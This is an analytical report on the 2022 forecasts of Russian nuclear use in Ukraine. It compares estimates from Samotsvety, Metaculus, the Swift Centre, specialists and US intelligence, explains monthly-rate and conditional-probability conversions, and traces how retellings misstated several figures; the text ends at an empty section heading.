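# What the 2022 nuclear escalation forecasts reveal about estimating rare catastrophes

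## The nuclear scare of 2022 and how probabilities are stated

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and over the following months its leaders repeatedly hinted that they might use nuclear weapons. No country had used one in war since 1945. Forecasting groups, markets, academics and governments estimated how likely Russia was to use them, and many gave a numerical probability.

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, but estimates in 2022 of how likely it was to do so varied widely. In early October 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) collected seven estimates of the chance that it would happen within a month, ranging from 0.1% to 27%. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* cites commentators who gave figures from 10% to 25%. According to an account by the journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation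 Risks* (2025), US intelligence agencies put the chance at 50% if Ukrainian forces encircled the Russian troops at the southern city of Kherson.

Some of this spread arises because the forecasts answered different questions. A forecast for one month should be lower than a forecast for a year, and the 50% was conditional on an encirclement. But the seven Samotsvety forecasters answered the same question, presumably with much the same news, and their highest estimate was still 270 times their lowest.

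### From the invasion to the retreat from Kherson

In the speech that opened the war, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who stood in Russia's way would face consequences unprecedented in their history. Most analysts heard an implicit nuclear threat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2022), but few took it as a threat to strike Ukraine. They thought Putin wanted to scare the United States and NATO out of intervening. On 27 February he ordered Russia's deterrence forces into "a special mode of combat service", as translated in DW's *Putin puts nuclear 'deterrence' forces on alert* (2022). It was unclear what the order changed in practice. A day later the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said it meant more personnel.

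That explanation is one of more than 200 statements and actions that Horovitz and Stolze (2023), in *Nuclear rhetoric and escalation management in Russia's war against Ukraine*, sorted into threats, warnings and attempts to calm tensions. They found three peaks of threatening talk: the first days of the war, the last week of April and the last ten days of September. Between these peaks, Russian officials often played down the nuclear risk, as when Shoigu said in August that Russia had no military need for nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Over the whole period to June 2023, Horovitz and Stolze counted 15 Russian threats, 66 warnings and 29 calming statements, so anyone forecasting from rhetoric alone could have found plenty of support for predicting either escalation or restraint.

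The September peak came as Ukraine was retaking large areas. On 21 September Putin announced a mobilisation and promised to defend Russia's territorial integrity with every weapon available. He added, "This is not a bluff" (translation from JURIST's *Putin escalates Ukraine rhetoric with mobilization executive order, nuclear threats, annexation hints*, 2022). On 30 September he annexed four Ukrainian provinces, so by Moscow's account Ukrainian soldiers advancing there were now attacking Russia.

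Analysts disagreed about how much this mattered. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 21* found nothing in the nuclear passage that departed from formal Kremlin policy. *Russia Threatens Ukraine with Nuclear Weapons* (2022), from the Polish institute PISM, noted that Russia's official threshold for nuclear use was a threat to the "very existence" of the state, and that Ukraine recovering its own land did not meet it. Putin might still see defeat as a threat to his regime, and nobody outside the Kremlin knew which territorial loss, if any, he would treat as grounds for nuclear use.

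On 6 October President Joe Biden told donors in New York that the world had not faced "the prospect of Armageddon" since the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He also said Putin was "not joking" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden at Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee Reception*, 2022). The next day US officials said they saw no sign of an imminent strike, and on 11 October Biden said he did not think Putin would use a nuclear weapon.

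The last alarm began on 23 October, when Shoigu told his American, British and French counterparts that Ukraine might set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The three governments rejected the claim as false and worried that Russia was preparing a pretext. Four days later Putin said that using nuclear weapons in Ukraine made no political or military sense. Horovitz and Stolze title their November chapter "The sudden demise of nuclear rhetoric". The Russian army withdrew from Kherson city that month, according to the news item *US Thought Risk of Russia Using a Nuclear Weapon Was at 50%*. Russia lost the only regional capital it had captured since the invasion but did not use a nuclear weapon to keep it.

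### Tactical and strategic weapons

Nearly everyone who feared a nuclear strike in Ukraine was thinking of a tactical weapon. Tactical, or nonstrategic, nuclear weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, against troops, bases or supply lines, to support a limited military aim. Strategic weapons are meant to destroy the enemy country's ability to fight at all by hitting its industry, power systems, communications and leadership.

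These definitions depend on a weapon's mission, which nobody can tell by looking at the weapon. During the Cold War, analysts therefore went by range and by yield, the size of the explosion. The Congressional Research Service explains why neither works well. Some early Soviet submarine missiles flew only about 500 miles, yet they were strategic because the submarines patrolled close to American shores. The United States classed its intermediate-range missiles in Europe as nonstrategic, although they could reach central targets in the Soviet Union. Heavy bombers, the classic strategic system, can carry low-yield weapons. The usual solution is to count as nonstrategic any weapon that the strategic arms treaties leave out. By that measure, Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000 nonstrategic warheads in early 2022 and the United States had about 230.

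Even "tactical" nuclear weapons are large by ordinary standards. Russia's have yields of 1 to 50 kilotons, according to the security scholar J. Andrés Gannon in *If Russia Goes Nuclear*. A kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a yield of about 15 kilotons. In *Ukraine War and Nuclear Risks*, a briefing from the week of the scare, Hans Kristensen (2022) said that any use of the weapons would be strategic, and he preferred to classify them by range.

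For a forecaster, the most useful difference between Russia's strategic and tactical nuclear weapons is where Russia keeps them. Strategic weapons are on alert and Russia could fire them quickly. Tactical warheads are in central storage, and Russian troops would have to remove, transport and ready them first. American intelligence therefore had some chance of seeing a tactical strike coming. US officials said several times that autumn that they saw no preparations, which was real evidence about the coming days but much weaker evidence about the coming year. PISM thought Russia might stage preparations openly just to raise the pressure, so seeing them would not have proved that a strike was coming.

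Specialists also doubted that such a strike would help Russia much. Ukrainian forces were dispersed and mobile, so Russia would have needed many warheads to change the course of the fighting, and would have had to detonate some of them close to its own troops. PISM thought Russia would be more likely to use nuclear weapons against infrastructure or in a demonstration blast over an uninhabited area such as the Black Sea.

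### Why a strike in Ukraine and a wider nuclear war are separate events

In this report, "first use" means the detonation of at least one nuclear weapon as an act of hostility in the Ukraine war, excluding tests and dirty bombs. The "escalation step" means the move from first use to nuclear strikes beyond Ukraine, or to a nuclear war between Russia and NATO. People who spoke in 2022 of "the risk of nuclear war" often did not distinguish between the two.

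Several decisions lie between a Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine and a nuclear attack on a NATO country. Ukraine was not a member of NATO, so the allies were not obliged to fight for it, and they could have responded without nuclear weapons. Horovitz and Stolze record that the United States, Britain and France warned Russia in October 2022 of conventional retaliation, and President Emmanuel Macron said publicly that France would "evidently" not answer a strike on Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Russia would then have had to decide whether to attack NATO, and with what. In the Swift Centre's *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon*, forecasters thought it more likely than not that some NATO country's forces would enter Ukraine after a detonation, and gave an American nuclear strike on Russia about one chance in nine.

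Biden, by contrast, said on 6 October that he doubted anyone could easily use a tactical weapon "and not end up with Armageddon". The physicist Max Tegmark held a similar view. In an October 2022 post that gave an "imminent" global nuclear war one chance in six, he put 70% on rapid escalation to all-out nuclear war once the two sides had begun striking each other. The long history of nuclear near misses had convinced him that both governments were worse at de-escalating than at escalating. This is a serious argument for a high probability of escalation, but it has no bearing on how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon in the first place.

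### Who made the estimates

Superforecasters are people selected for their accuracy on many short-range questions. Most have no special knowledge of nuclear weapons. UnHerd (2022) published the October forecasts of the Swift Centre's panel, which mixed superforecasters with finance professionals. Samotsvety is a smaller, similar group that posts its past results for readers to check.

Forecasting platforms gather estimates from larger crowds online. One of them, Metaculus, also recruited a team of its own "Pro Forecasters" for the project that became *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*. The exact wording of a platform's question matters a good deal. An underground test in the Arctic would have made the answer "yes" to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia test or use a nuclear weapon in the next month?* (2022), which drew 129 forecasters, but it would not have counted in Good Judgment Open's *Before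 1 April 2023, will Russia detonate a nuclear device* (2022), which concerned detonations outside Russian territory. A warning shot over the open Black Sea would have counted in both, though it is debatable whether it would have been an "act of hostility", as the Swift Centre's question required.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so they have a financial reason to be right. If a contract that pays one dollar sells for six cents, observers read the price as a probability of about 6%. Contracts on Russian nuclear use in 2022 sold for roughly that price on the market Polymarket in early October, as a reader noted under Samotsvety's post.

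Specialists in the subject mostly described the risk in words rather than numbers. PISM called the risk "remote" and Gannon called the odds "slim". One reader may take "remote" to mean one in a hundred and another one in ten, so it is hard to judge afterwards whether the specialist was right. Some specialists avoided numbers on principle. One, writing later for Metaculus, had happily run forecasting exercises on North Korean nuclear tests but thought nuclear use was different, because nuclear weapons had been used in only one war and few lessons could be drawn from it.

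Intelligence agencies have secret sources that the other forecasters lack. The American estimate drew on what Woodward, quoted in ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, calls "highly sensitive, credible conversations inside the Kremlin". But agencies rarely publish their forecasts, and outsiders who learn of one from a journalist cannot inspect the reasoning.

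### What the numbers mean

In everyday use, a probability is often a frequency. For example, a fair die lands on six about one time in six. The Russian nuclear expert Pavel Podvig argued in 2022 that nuclear strikes are too rare to have a usable frequency, and that a probability for the next one is therefore meaningless.

The forecasters' probabilities were degrees of belief. Someone who gives first use a 5% chance considers it about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of twenty. People can form degrees of belief without a long history of similar events, and they revise them as news arrives. These beliefs also vary from person to person. According to the Brookings commentary, President John F. Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one half, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought they were one in 100. The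 commentary concludes that nobody can judge between such estimates and that analysts should stop giving them. The researchers Scoblic and Mandel, writing for CNN (2022) in June, thought the estimates were worth making because explicit numbers help people set priorities and later notice where they went wrong.

Odds express a probability as the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Odds make differences between small probabilities easier to see. On a chart, 0.1% and 1% both look close to zero, but as odds they are 1 to 999 and 1 to 99, which differ by a factor of about ten.

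A conditional probability is the chance of one event if another happens. Samotsvety's forecasters together put the chance of first nuclear use within a month at 5.3%. If that happened, they put the chance of nuclear conflict spreading beyond Ukraine within a further month at 2.5%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.13% chance of both events, or about one in 750. An unconditional probability of wider nuclear war would also have to include wars that didn't begin with nuclear use in Ukraine. One Samotsvety forecaster thought most of the danger came from accidental launches of this kind, after a false alarm.

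Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred events, about ten should occur. If thirty do, the forecaster's probabilities are too low. This partly answers the Brookings objection, since a long record shows whose degrees of belief deserve attention, even though a single question cannot. Calibration is hard to check for very low probabilities, because testing someone's 0.1% forecasts would take thousands of them, and few people have made that many.

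Forecasters' habits for coping with this affect the figures they publish. In 2022 Metaculus didn't accept forecasts below 1%, so a published 1% there could mean 1% or anything less. A Samotsvety member cited a rule of thumb from Good Judgment Open that forecasters should never go below 5% when the outcome depends on one person's decision, because outsiders cannot see that person's reasons. Nuclear use in Ukraine depended on Putin more than on anyone else, but three of the seven Samotsvety forecasts for the coming month were under 5%.

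## What forecasters, officials and specialists estimated in 2022

Forecasts of first use in 2022 covered periods from one month to a year, so their percentages are not directly comparable. A 9% chance over nearly seven months implies a lower monthly risk than a 5% chance over one month. To compare forecasts, we can convert each to a monthly rate, which is the chance per month it implies if the risk stays constant over the whole period.

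Call the monthly rate m. The chance of getting through one month without nuclear use is 1 − m, and the chance of getting through n months is (1 − m)^n. A forecaster who gives nuclear use a probability of p over those n months gives 1 − p to getting through them safely. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

monthly rate = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

Samotsvety's October forecast gave a 16% chance of nuclear use in the following year, and so an 84% chance of no use. The twelfth root of 0.84 is about 0.986, so the monthly risk is about 1.4%. Dividing 16% by twelve gives 1.3%, which is close enough for most purposes, but this shortcut becomes inaccurate for larger risks. A monthly risk of 5.3% comes to 48% over a year, whereas multiplying by twelve gives 64%.

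### Estimates from March to November

The first estimates were low. On 24 March, Metaculus's 13 Pro Forecasters, recruited mainly from the top 2% of its users by score, had a median forecast of at most 1% for a nuclear detonation in Ukraine before 2023. Samotsvety (2022) commissioned Clay Graubard, a forecaster who had followed the war closely, to check its March forecasts, and he put the chance of nuclear escalation in Ukraine at 3%, with a range of 1% to 8%. In late June, Scoblic and Mandel reported that superforecasters at Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, saw a 2% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon outside its territory before 5 August.

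By October most figures were several times higher. Some are available only because Samotsvety mentioned them for comparison, including the Metaculus community's 7% and an unnamed former senior US official's 20%. Each monthly rate in the table covers the period from the date of the forecast to the end of its time span.

| Source | Date in 2022 | Event | Time span | Stated figure | Monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
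| Graubard, for Samotsvety | March | Nuclear escalation in Ukraine | Not stated | 3% | 0.25% if the span was a year |
| Metaculus Pro Forecasters | 24 March | Any nuclear detonation in Ukraine | To end of 2022 | At most 1% | At most 0.11% |
| Metaculus Pro Forecasters | 24 March | Russian detonation that kills someone outside Russia | To end of 2022 | 2% | 0.22% |
| Metaculus Pro Forecasters | 24 March | Any Russian detonation, including tests | To end of 2022 | 11% | 1.2% |
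| Good Judgment superforecasters, in Scoblic and Mandel | Reported in late June | Russian use outside Russia | To 5 August | 2% | 0.4% to 1.6%, depending on the forecast's date |
| Former US official, in Samotsvety | Before October | Russian use of nuclear weapons | To end of 2022 | 20% | 7.2% if made in late September |
| Samotsvety | 3 October | Russian use in Ukraine | One month | 5.3% | 5.3% |
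| Samotsvety | 3 October | Russian use in Ukraine | One year | 16% | 1.4% |
| Metaculus community, in Samotsvety | Early October | Any nuclear detonation in Ukraine | To end of 2022 | 7% | 2.4% |
| Polymarket, in a comment on Samotsvety | Early October | Offensive Russian use | To end of 2022 | About 6% | 2.1% |
| Swift Centre, in UnHerd (2022) | Early October | Hostile detonation in Europe | To 30 April 2023 | 9% | 1.4% |
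| Swift Centre | Late October | Hostile detonation in Europe | To 30 April 2023 | 4% | 0.7% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, then called INFER | 6 October to 6 November | Russian test or use | One month | 7.71% | 7.7% |

The 13 forecasters in the Metaculus rows gave medians of 11%, 2% and at most 1% for three different events, on the same day and for the same time span. Most of the 11% came from the chance of a nuclear test. The forecasters thought a well-publicised test might frighten Russia's opponents with less risk of retaliation than a strike. Quoting 11% as their estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack would overstate it at least fivefold.

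The forecasters gave a 2% chance to a nuclear death anywhere outside Russia and at most 1% to a detonation in Ukraine, although Ukraine was the obvious place for such a death. They thought nuclear escalation was most likely to start with an accident or a false alarm, and a war that started that way could have killed people in other countries first. The platform also did not accept forecasts below 1% for Ukraine, so it is unclear how much lower the forecasters would have gone. It did accept lower figures for a full-scale war, with at least 100 warheads launched by each side, and the median forecast was 0.35%.

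The INFER question, which also included tests, has the highest monthly rate in the table. If use made up about two-elevenths of the total, as in the March forecasts, then 7.7% for "test or use" would mean about 1.4% for use alone. This is only a rough guess, because that share may well have changed by October. The crowd's 129 members made 182 forecasts in the first month, so at least 76 of them did not update their forecasts in that time. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's later scoring periods, the final figure was 4% in early December and 6% on 1 February 2023, when the question closed.

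Good Judgment's 2% is hard to convert to a monthly rate because Scoblic and Mandel did not say when the superforecasters made it. A Good Judgment Open question with the same deadline, *Before 5 August 2022, will Russia detonate a nuclear device* (2022), opened on 4 March. If the 2% dates from about then, it covers five months and the monthly rate is 0.4%. If the superforecasters still held that view when the CNN article appeared in late June, it covers less than six weeks and the monthly rate is 1.6%.

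The final crowd forecasts on Good Judgment Open are even less useful, because they date from the closing day, when only hours of risk remained. They were 0% for the August question, 0.49% for the question with an April 2023 deadline, and 1.22% for a question sponsored by The Economist, *Before 1 October 2023, will Russia detonate a nuclear device* (2022). No sensible forecaster thought on 30 September 2023 that there was a 1.22% chance of a Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine by the next morning. Most of that figure probably came from people who had made a forecast months earlier and forgotten about it. Closing figures should therefore not be compared with forecasts from October 2022.

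The former official's 20% estimate has a similar problem, because its date is unclear. Nuño Sempere of Samotsvety wrote only that the official had "previously" given a 20% chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon by the end of the year. That works out to 7.2% a month if the official gave the estimate in late September, but about 2.5% a month if it was given at the start of April. Sempere thought the figure was too high when he heard it, but by October he considered it reasonable and regretted not deferring to the official more.

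Differences in wording may not explain every gap between forecasts. In October, Samotsvety quoted two Metaculus community forecasts, one giving 7% to a death from a deliberate nuclear detonation by 2024 and the other giving 12% to a death from a non-test detonation before 2024. Taken literally, the difference implies a chance of about 5% that a nuclear accident or unauthorised launch would kill someone, which seems far too high. More likely, different people answered the two questions, or one of the forecasts was out of date.

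### A risk concentrated in the first weeks

The table lists two October estimates from Samotsvety, 5.3% and 1.4% a month, both from the same seven forecasters. The estimates are compatible only if the forecasters expected the danger to pass quickly, because a constant 5.3% a month would give 48% for the year, three times the estimate they gave.

The group's two forecasts imply that it thought October was roughly five times as dangerous as an average month afterwards. It put the chance of no nuclear use at 94.7% for the first month and 84% for the whole year. The chance of no use in the remaining eleven months, if there was none in the first, was therefore 0.84 ÷ 0.947, or 88.7%. That leaves a risk of 11.3% over eleven months, or about 1.1% a month, compared with 5.3% in October.

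The individual forecasts show the same pattern. A constant risk would put about a twelfth of the year's probability, or 8%, in the first month. When each forecaster's answers for the month and the year are matched by their position in the published lists, the first month's share ranges from 18% to 71%. One of the seven forecasters wrote that they had deliberately "frontloaded" the risk. A reader on the forum estimated 4% for the month and 6% for the year, which puts two-thirds of the year's probability in the first month.

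Most of the October forecasts are surprisingly close once this decline in monthly risk is taken into account. Samotsvety's risk of 5.3% in the first month and 1.1% in each later month adds up to about 7% by the end of 2022. The Metaculus community's forecast for almost the same event was 7%, and Polymarket's was about 6%. By 30 April 2023, Samotsvety's cumulative risk reaches about 11%, compared with the Swift Centre's 9%. The monthly rates in the table differ by up to a factor of four because the formula assumes constant risk, which Samotsvety's forecasters did not.

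This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. About two people forecast for both Samotsvety and the Swift Centre, according to a comment by a Samotsvety member, and everyone could read everyone else's numbers. Market prices also have their own distortions. Within Samotsvety, forecasts for the month ranged from 0.1% to 27%, so a small change in the panel or the arithmetic could have changed the result substantially. Samotsvety first posted 8.6% for the month and 23% for the year. A reader pointed out that these did not fit the individual forecasts, and the calculation turned out to have left out one forecaster.

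The forecasters lowered their estimates as October went on. On 19 October a Samotsvety member wrote that the group's figures already felt dated, and that the few additional forecasters he had since polled gave estimates below the original result. The Swift Centre asked its panel the same question again after three weeks and got 4% (4.3% before rounding), down from 9%. Only a little of this fall came from the shorter time left until 30 April, since an unchanged monthly rate would have lowered the forecast from 9% to about 8%.

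The rest came from a change of mind about Russia. Russia had just mobilised hundreds of thousands of men and begun a campaign against Ukraine's power supply, and one Swift Centre forecaster asked whether these looked like "the actions of a man who thinks he's out of conventional options". Putin could also blow up the Kakhovka dam, which would do great damage without using nuclear weapons. Several forecasters doubted that his subordinates would carry out a nuclear order. Others mentioned American retaliation, the loss of Chinese support, and the risk that somebody would kill or overthrow Putin.

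### What would have raised the risk

The first Swift Centre forecast came with the year's most detailed conditional questions on what might drive Russia to nuclear use. The panel estimated how likely Ukraine was to retake particular places before 1 April 2023, and how likely a hostile nuclear detonation in Europe would be in the 30 days after each success. As a benchmark, the Centre spread its 9% forecast evenly over the whole period, which gave 1.3% per 30 days.

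| If this happened | Chance that it would happen | Chance of a nuclear detonation in the next 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine takes Sievierodonetsk | 71% | 3.3% |
| Ukraine takes Melitopol | 48% | 5.1% |
| Ukraine takes Chaplynka | 44% | 5.5% |
| Ukraine takes Mariupol | 21% | 1.6% |
| Russia loses all of Kherson and Zaporizhia provinces | 31% | 3.2% |
| Russia loses all of Donetsk and Luhansk provinces | 18% | 1.2% |
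| Putin leaves office | 10.5% | 2% |

The panel put the risk at about four times the benchmark if Russia lost Chaplynka, on the approach to Crimea, but barely above the benchmark if it lost Mariupol, a much larger city that it had fought over for months. The difference makes sense because the forecasts were conditional. The panel was estimating the risk in a world where Russia had lost Mariupol, not how angry the loss would make Putin. One forecaster thought that in such a world the whole Russian line would probably have collapsed. According to UnHerd, most of the panel expected that if Russia used nuclear weapons at all, it would do so before losing Mariupol. If Russia had already passed up those earlier occasions, one forecaster wrote, "I highly doubt this would be the turning point".

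The same reasoning explains the low figure for Donetsk and Luhansk. The forecasters thought a failed coup against Putin was 15% likely, but they disagreed about how it would affect him. Some expected it to make him reckless, while others expected him to avoid anything that would weaken his position further.

The conditional forecasts are compatible with the overall 9%, but only if some of the periods they cover overlapped or little risk lay outside them. Multiplying the two columns gives 2.3% for nuclear use in the month after Sievierodonetsk fell, and 2.4% each for Melitopol and Chaplynka. If those months never overlapped, they would account for about 7 of the 9 percentage points, leaving about 2 for the remaining months and for a strike before any Ukrainian success. The months would probably have overlapped, since Melitopol and Chaplynka are both in the south and might have fallen in the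 same offensive. Even so, the 9% depended heavily on the expectation of further Ukrainian advances. Ukraine took none of the four cities by the deadline, so nobody can test the conditional forecasts.

### Judgments in words

Most officials and specialists gave no number. In late September, US officials told CNN that the nuclear threat was "elevated" compared with earlier in the year and that Russian use of a nuclear weapon was perhaps more likely than at any time since the invasion, but still not probable. They based this view mainly on Putin's rhetoric and an analysis of his mindset as his army lost ground, according to the CNN report, which KSL republished as *US believes it's unlikely Putin will use a nuclear weapon*. Two sources said there was no hard intelligence that Russia was considering nuclear use more seriously.

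At that point the officials seem to have been working from much the same material as the public forecasters, with the important addition that they had seen no weapons moving. The 50% estimate, which was conditional on Kherson, became public only later. The officials' words are also compatible with every October figure in the table, because "elevated" means higher than usual without specifying how high, and "not probable" rules out only figures above 50%.

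Ukrainian intelligence sounded far more alarmed. Mellor (2022) reported on 30 September, in *Probability of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons is ‘very high’*, that its deputy chief, Vadym Skibitsky, rated the threat "very high". Skibitsky expected Russia to target concentrations of troops and equipment, command centres and critical infrastructure. He said everything depended on how the battle developed, and gave no time span.

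Skibitsky was rating a threat, and a threat level often combines how likely an attack is with how much damage it would do. A 5% chance of a nuclear strike on one's own country could reasonably count as a very high threat, so "very high" should not be read as, say, 80%. The headline of Mellor's article used "probability" instead of "threat", which makes the disagreement with the forecasters look much larger than it may have been.

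Specialists outside government, by contrast, tended to consider nuclear use unlikely. SWP (2022), a German foreign policy institute, concluded from its chronology of the war's nuclear rhetoric that Moscow had carefully calibrated its threats to keep NATO out and discourage aid to Ukraine. It added that nuclear use could not "be fully discounted", especially if the war endangered the regime's survival. British Pugwash's *The Extension of Russian Nuclear Weapon Use Risk to the Ukrainian Theatre*, written after the annexations, judged the probability "still not high". It acknowledged that the annexations had widened the scope for miscalculation, but considered it barely conceivable that Ukrainian operations in the annexed provinces would threaten the Russian state's existence. It also expected a strike on a country without nuclear weapons to outrage many other non-nuclear states.

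Pavel Podvig, who rejected numerical estimates, gave the most specific of these verbal judgments. On 18 October, Podvig (2022) wrote in *A Russian Nuclear Strike on Ukraine Is Not a Threat* that the world was "at least several steps away" from nuclear use. Russian officials would first have to change their public position, since they had spoken of defending Russia against the West and none had suggested Ukraine as a nuclear target. Then the military would have to take warheads out of storage, which Western agencies would probably notice. Only the last step, Putin's decision, was likely to stay hidden.

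Like other specialists, he saw little use for nuclear weapons on the battlefield. He thought a strike meant to shock Ukraine into surrender would have to kill tens of thousands of civilians or more, which made it even harder to order. But he acknowledged that after the events of that year, nothing could be ruled out.

Podvig's argument conflicts with Samotsvety's forecasts more over timing than over the general level of risk. If Russia had to pass through visible stages first, the coming weeks should have been relatively safe, and the danger would rise only after the first stages had occurred. Samotsvety instead put the highest monthly risk at the start. Yet the forecaster who had frontloaded the risk also expected warning signs before any strike. It is hard to hold both views strongly when no warning signs have appeared, unless the stages could follow one another within days.

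It is impossible to say how far the other specialists disagreed with the forecasters. Scoblic and Mandel note that NATO uses "highly unlikely" for any probability between 0% and 10%. The Swift Centre's 9%, Metaculus's 7% and Samotsvety's monthly 5.3% all fall within that range, and a specialist who called the risk "not high" could have accepted any of them.

### How retelling changed the estimates

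Several of the best-known numbers were reported to the public as estimates for the wrong event or time span. The errors are easy to check because the original forecasts are still online.

Scoblic and Mandel wrote for CNN that a well-regarded forecasting group, Samotsvety, saw a 0.8% risk of a Russian nuclear strike on London before February 2023. In Samotsvety's March post, 0.8% was the yearly risk of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO anywhere, and London had an 18% chance of being hit if such an exchange took place. The group's yearly figure for London was therefore about 0.14%, so the figure in CNN was more than five times too high.

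The time span was also wrong. Samotsvety had forecast only the month ending on 10 April, not the period to February 2023. It multiplied its monthly 0.067% by twelve, giving about 0.8%, for readers who preferred yearly units. A footnote in Samotsvety's *Media mentions* now corrects the description of the event and calls the 0.8% "annualized".

The mistake affected the article's argument. Scoblic and Mandel had calculated a 2.4% chance of a nuclear strike on NATO cities and checked its plausibility against other people's estimates. Their estimate was three times the 0.8% they quoted for London, but about 17 times the correct figure. Some of that gap is justified because "NATO cities" covers many more targets than London, but the comparison was much less reassuring than it seemed. Scoblic knew the original well, having published a long critique of it in the spring with a table that labelled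 the 0.8% correctly.

A smaller error concerned the period covered by an estimate in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). Samotsvety had estimated that staying in London carried a risk of 24 micromorts over the next month, but Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) introduced this as "24 micromorts per week", which makes the danger more than four times as great. The post correctly described Scoblic's estimate of 370 micromorts as an order of magnitude higher, since both figures were monthly. But a reader who converted the weekly figure to a monthly one would have found a ratio of less than four, when the true ratio was about 15.

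Samotsvety itself made the largest error, by misquoting Scoblic. Its October post lists his estimate as a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia killing at least one person "in the next month". Scoblic's own table gives 5% as the chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO, with at least 100 troops killed, within a year. He thought such a war had a 25% chance of turning nuclear, so his estimate for a nuclear exchange was 1.25% a year, or about 0.10% a month.

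The October post therefore overstated his estimate by a factor of 48. It confused the conventional war with the nuclear one, which accounts for a factor of four, and the year with the month, which accounts for a factor of twelve. Samotsvety then multiplied the 5% by Scoblic's 65% for London being hit and arrived at 3.2% for a nuclear attack on London within a month. With the correct estimate, the product is about 0.07%.

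Scoblic had warned that his 0.10% a month was a simplification. He expected conventional fighting to come before any nuclear exchange, so the risk was below that rate while NATO stayed out of the war and would be much higher once it joined. The conversion formula has the same weakness when applied to Samotsvety's October forecasts, except that Scoblic expected the dangerous months to come later, if at all.

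CNN, Astral Codex Ten and Samotsvety all overstated the risk. Three cases are too few to prove a tendency, but there is a reason to expect one. In a forecast with several steps, the probability shrinks at each step, so attaching an early figure to a later event, as CNN and Samotsvety both did, always overstates the risk. The final event, such as the destruction of a city or the start of a nuclear war, is also the one most readers care about, so it is the most likely to be given the wrong number.

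## The US intelligence estimate of 50 percent and the condition attached to it

The 50% estimate became public only in 2024. Bob Woodward's book *War*, published that October, describes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, staring "with dread" at an intelligence assessment in late September 2022. According to ABC News's summary of the book, US intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops at Kherson. Their earlier estimates were 5% and then 10%.

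Other journalists heard similar estimates from officials but describe the condition differently. Sanger, in *Biden’s Armageddon Moment*, reported earlier in 2024 that the CIA had warned of a "singular scenario" in which Ukrainian forces destroyed the Russian defensive lines and looked as if they might try to retake Crimea. The likelihood of nuclear use might then rise to 50% "or even higher". Environmental Health News' *A nuclear strike is more likely now that at any point* summarises another New York Times article, by W.J. Hennigan, which gave the odds as 50-50 if Ukraine breached Crimea's defences.

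Adam Entous's investigation "The Partnership", published in The New York Times in March 2025, was mostly about how American officers at a base in Wiesbaden, Germany, had been giving Ukraine the coordinates of Russian targets, as the newspaper's *Key takeaways from United States' secret military partnership with Ukraine* explains. It also gave new details about the nuclear scare, which 112.ua's *Russia prepared to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine in 2022* relays. In October 2022 American intelligence overheard the Russian general Sergei Surovikin discussing the use of tactical nuclear weapons to stop Ukrainian troops crossing the Dnipro and heading for Crimea. The agencies had put the risk of nuclear use at 5% to 10%. After the intercept they put it at 50% if the Russian defence collapsed.

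Two accounts give no number. In *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*, officials told Sciutto that they saw the loss of whole surrounded units as a "potential trigger". William Burns, then director of the CIA, spoke in September 2024 of "a genuine risk" in the autumn of 2022. NBC Boston also quotes him as saying the United States should not be "unnecessarily intimidated" by it.

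The clearest confirmation came in November 2025, when a student newspaper asked Sullivan whether the administration had taken Putin's threats too seriously. He replied that intelligence officials had told the president there was a 50-50 chance of nuclear use if there was "a catastrophic collapse of Russian lines" (The Dartmouth's *Jake Sullivan thinks ‘a lot’ about what ‘we could’ve done differently’* (2025)).

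Every account that gives a probability puts it at about 50%, conditional on a Russian military disaster in southern Ukraine. The accounts differ on whether the assessment dates from September or October, and on whether the disaster was the encirclement of one garrison or a wider collapse. Their agreement on the number is weaker evidence than it looks, because the journalists probably spoke to many of the same people. *How Biden Got Suckered by Putin* (Garrow, 2024), a hostile review of Woodward's book, jokes that Sullivan or Secretary of State Antony Blinken might as well have had a credit on the title page. The accounts are good evidence of what the agencies told the White House, but not independent evidence of what Putin would have done.

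### How the condition went missing

Many people who repeated the number left out the condition. On 8 October 2024 the Russian state agency TASS reported that the United States had seen a 50% chance of Russia using nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The headline *US Thought Risk of Russia Using a Nuclear Weapon Was at 50%* also omitted the condition, although the article mentioned Kherson. In a review of the book, Bergen (2024) wrote of a 50% chance that Putin might use a tactical weapon "during the Ukraine conflict", which removes the condition and extends the period to the whole war.

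Woodward contributed to the confusion. In CBS News' *Bob Woodward on "War"*, he said that the intelligence community "concluded that there was a 50 percent chance", and the programme's narration added "if it turned into a rout". *Excerpts From 'War'* also leaves out the condition in a passage that describes the assessment going from 5% to 10% to "a coin flip" without mentioning an encirclement. Anyone who read only that passage would reasonably conclude that in late September 2022 the US government thought a nuclear strike was as likely as not.

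The Nation (2026) made a different mistake by presenting an even chance as a certainty. Its article kept a condition of sorts, but claimed that intercepts "made clear" the Russians would use battlefield nuclear weapons.

### From a conditional figure to an unconditional one

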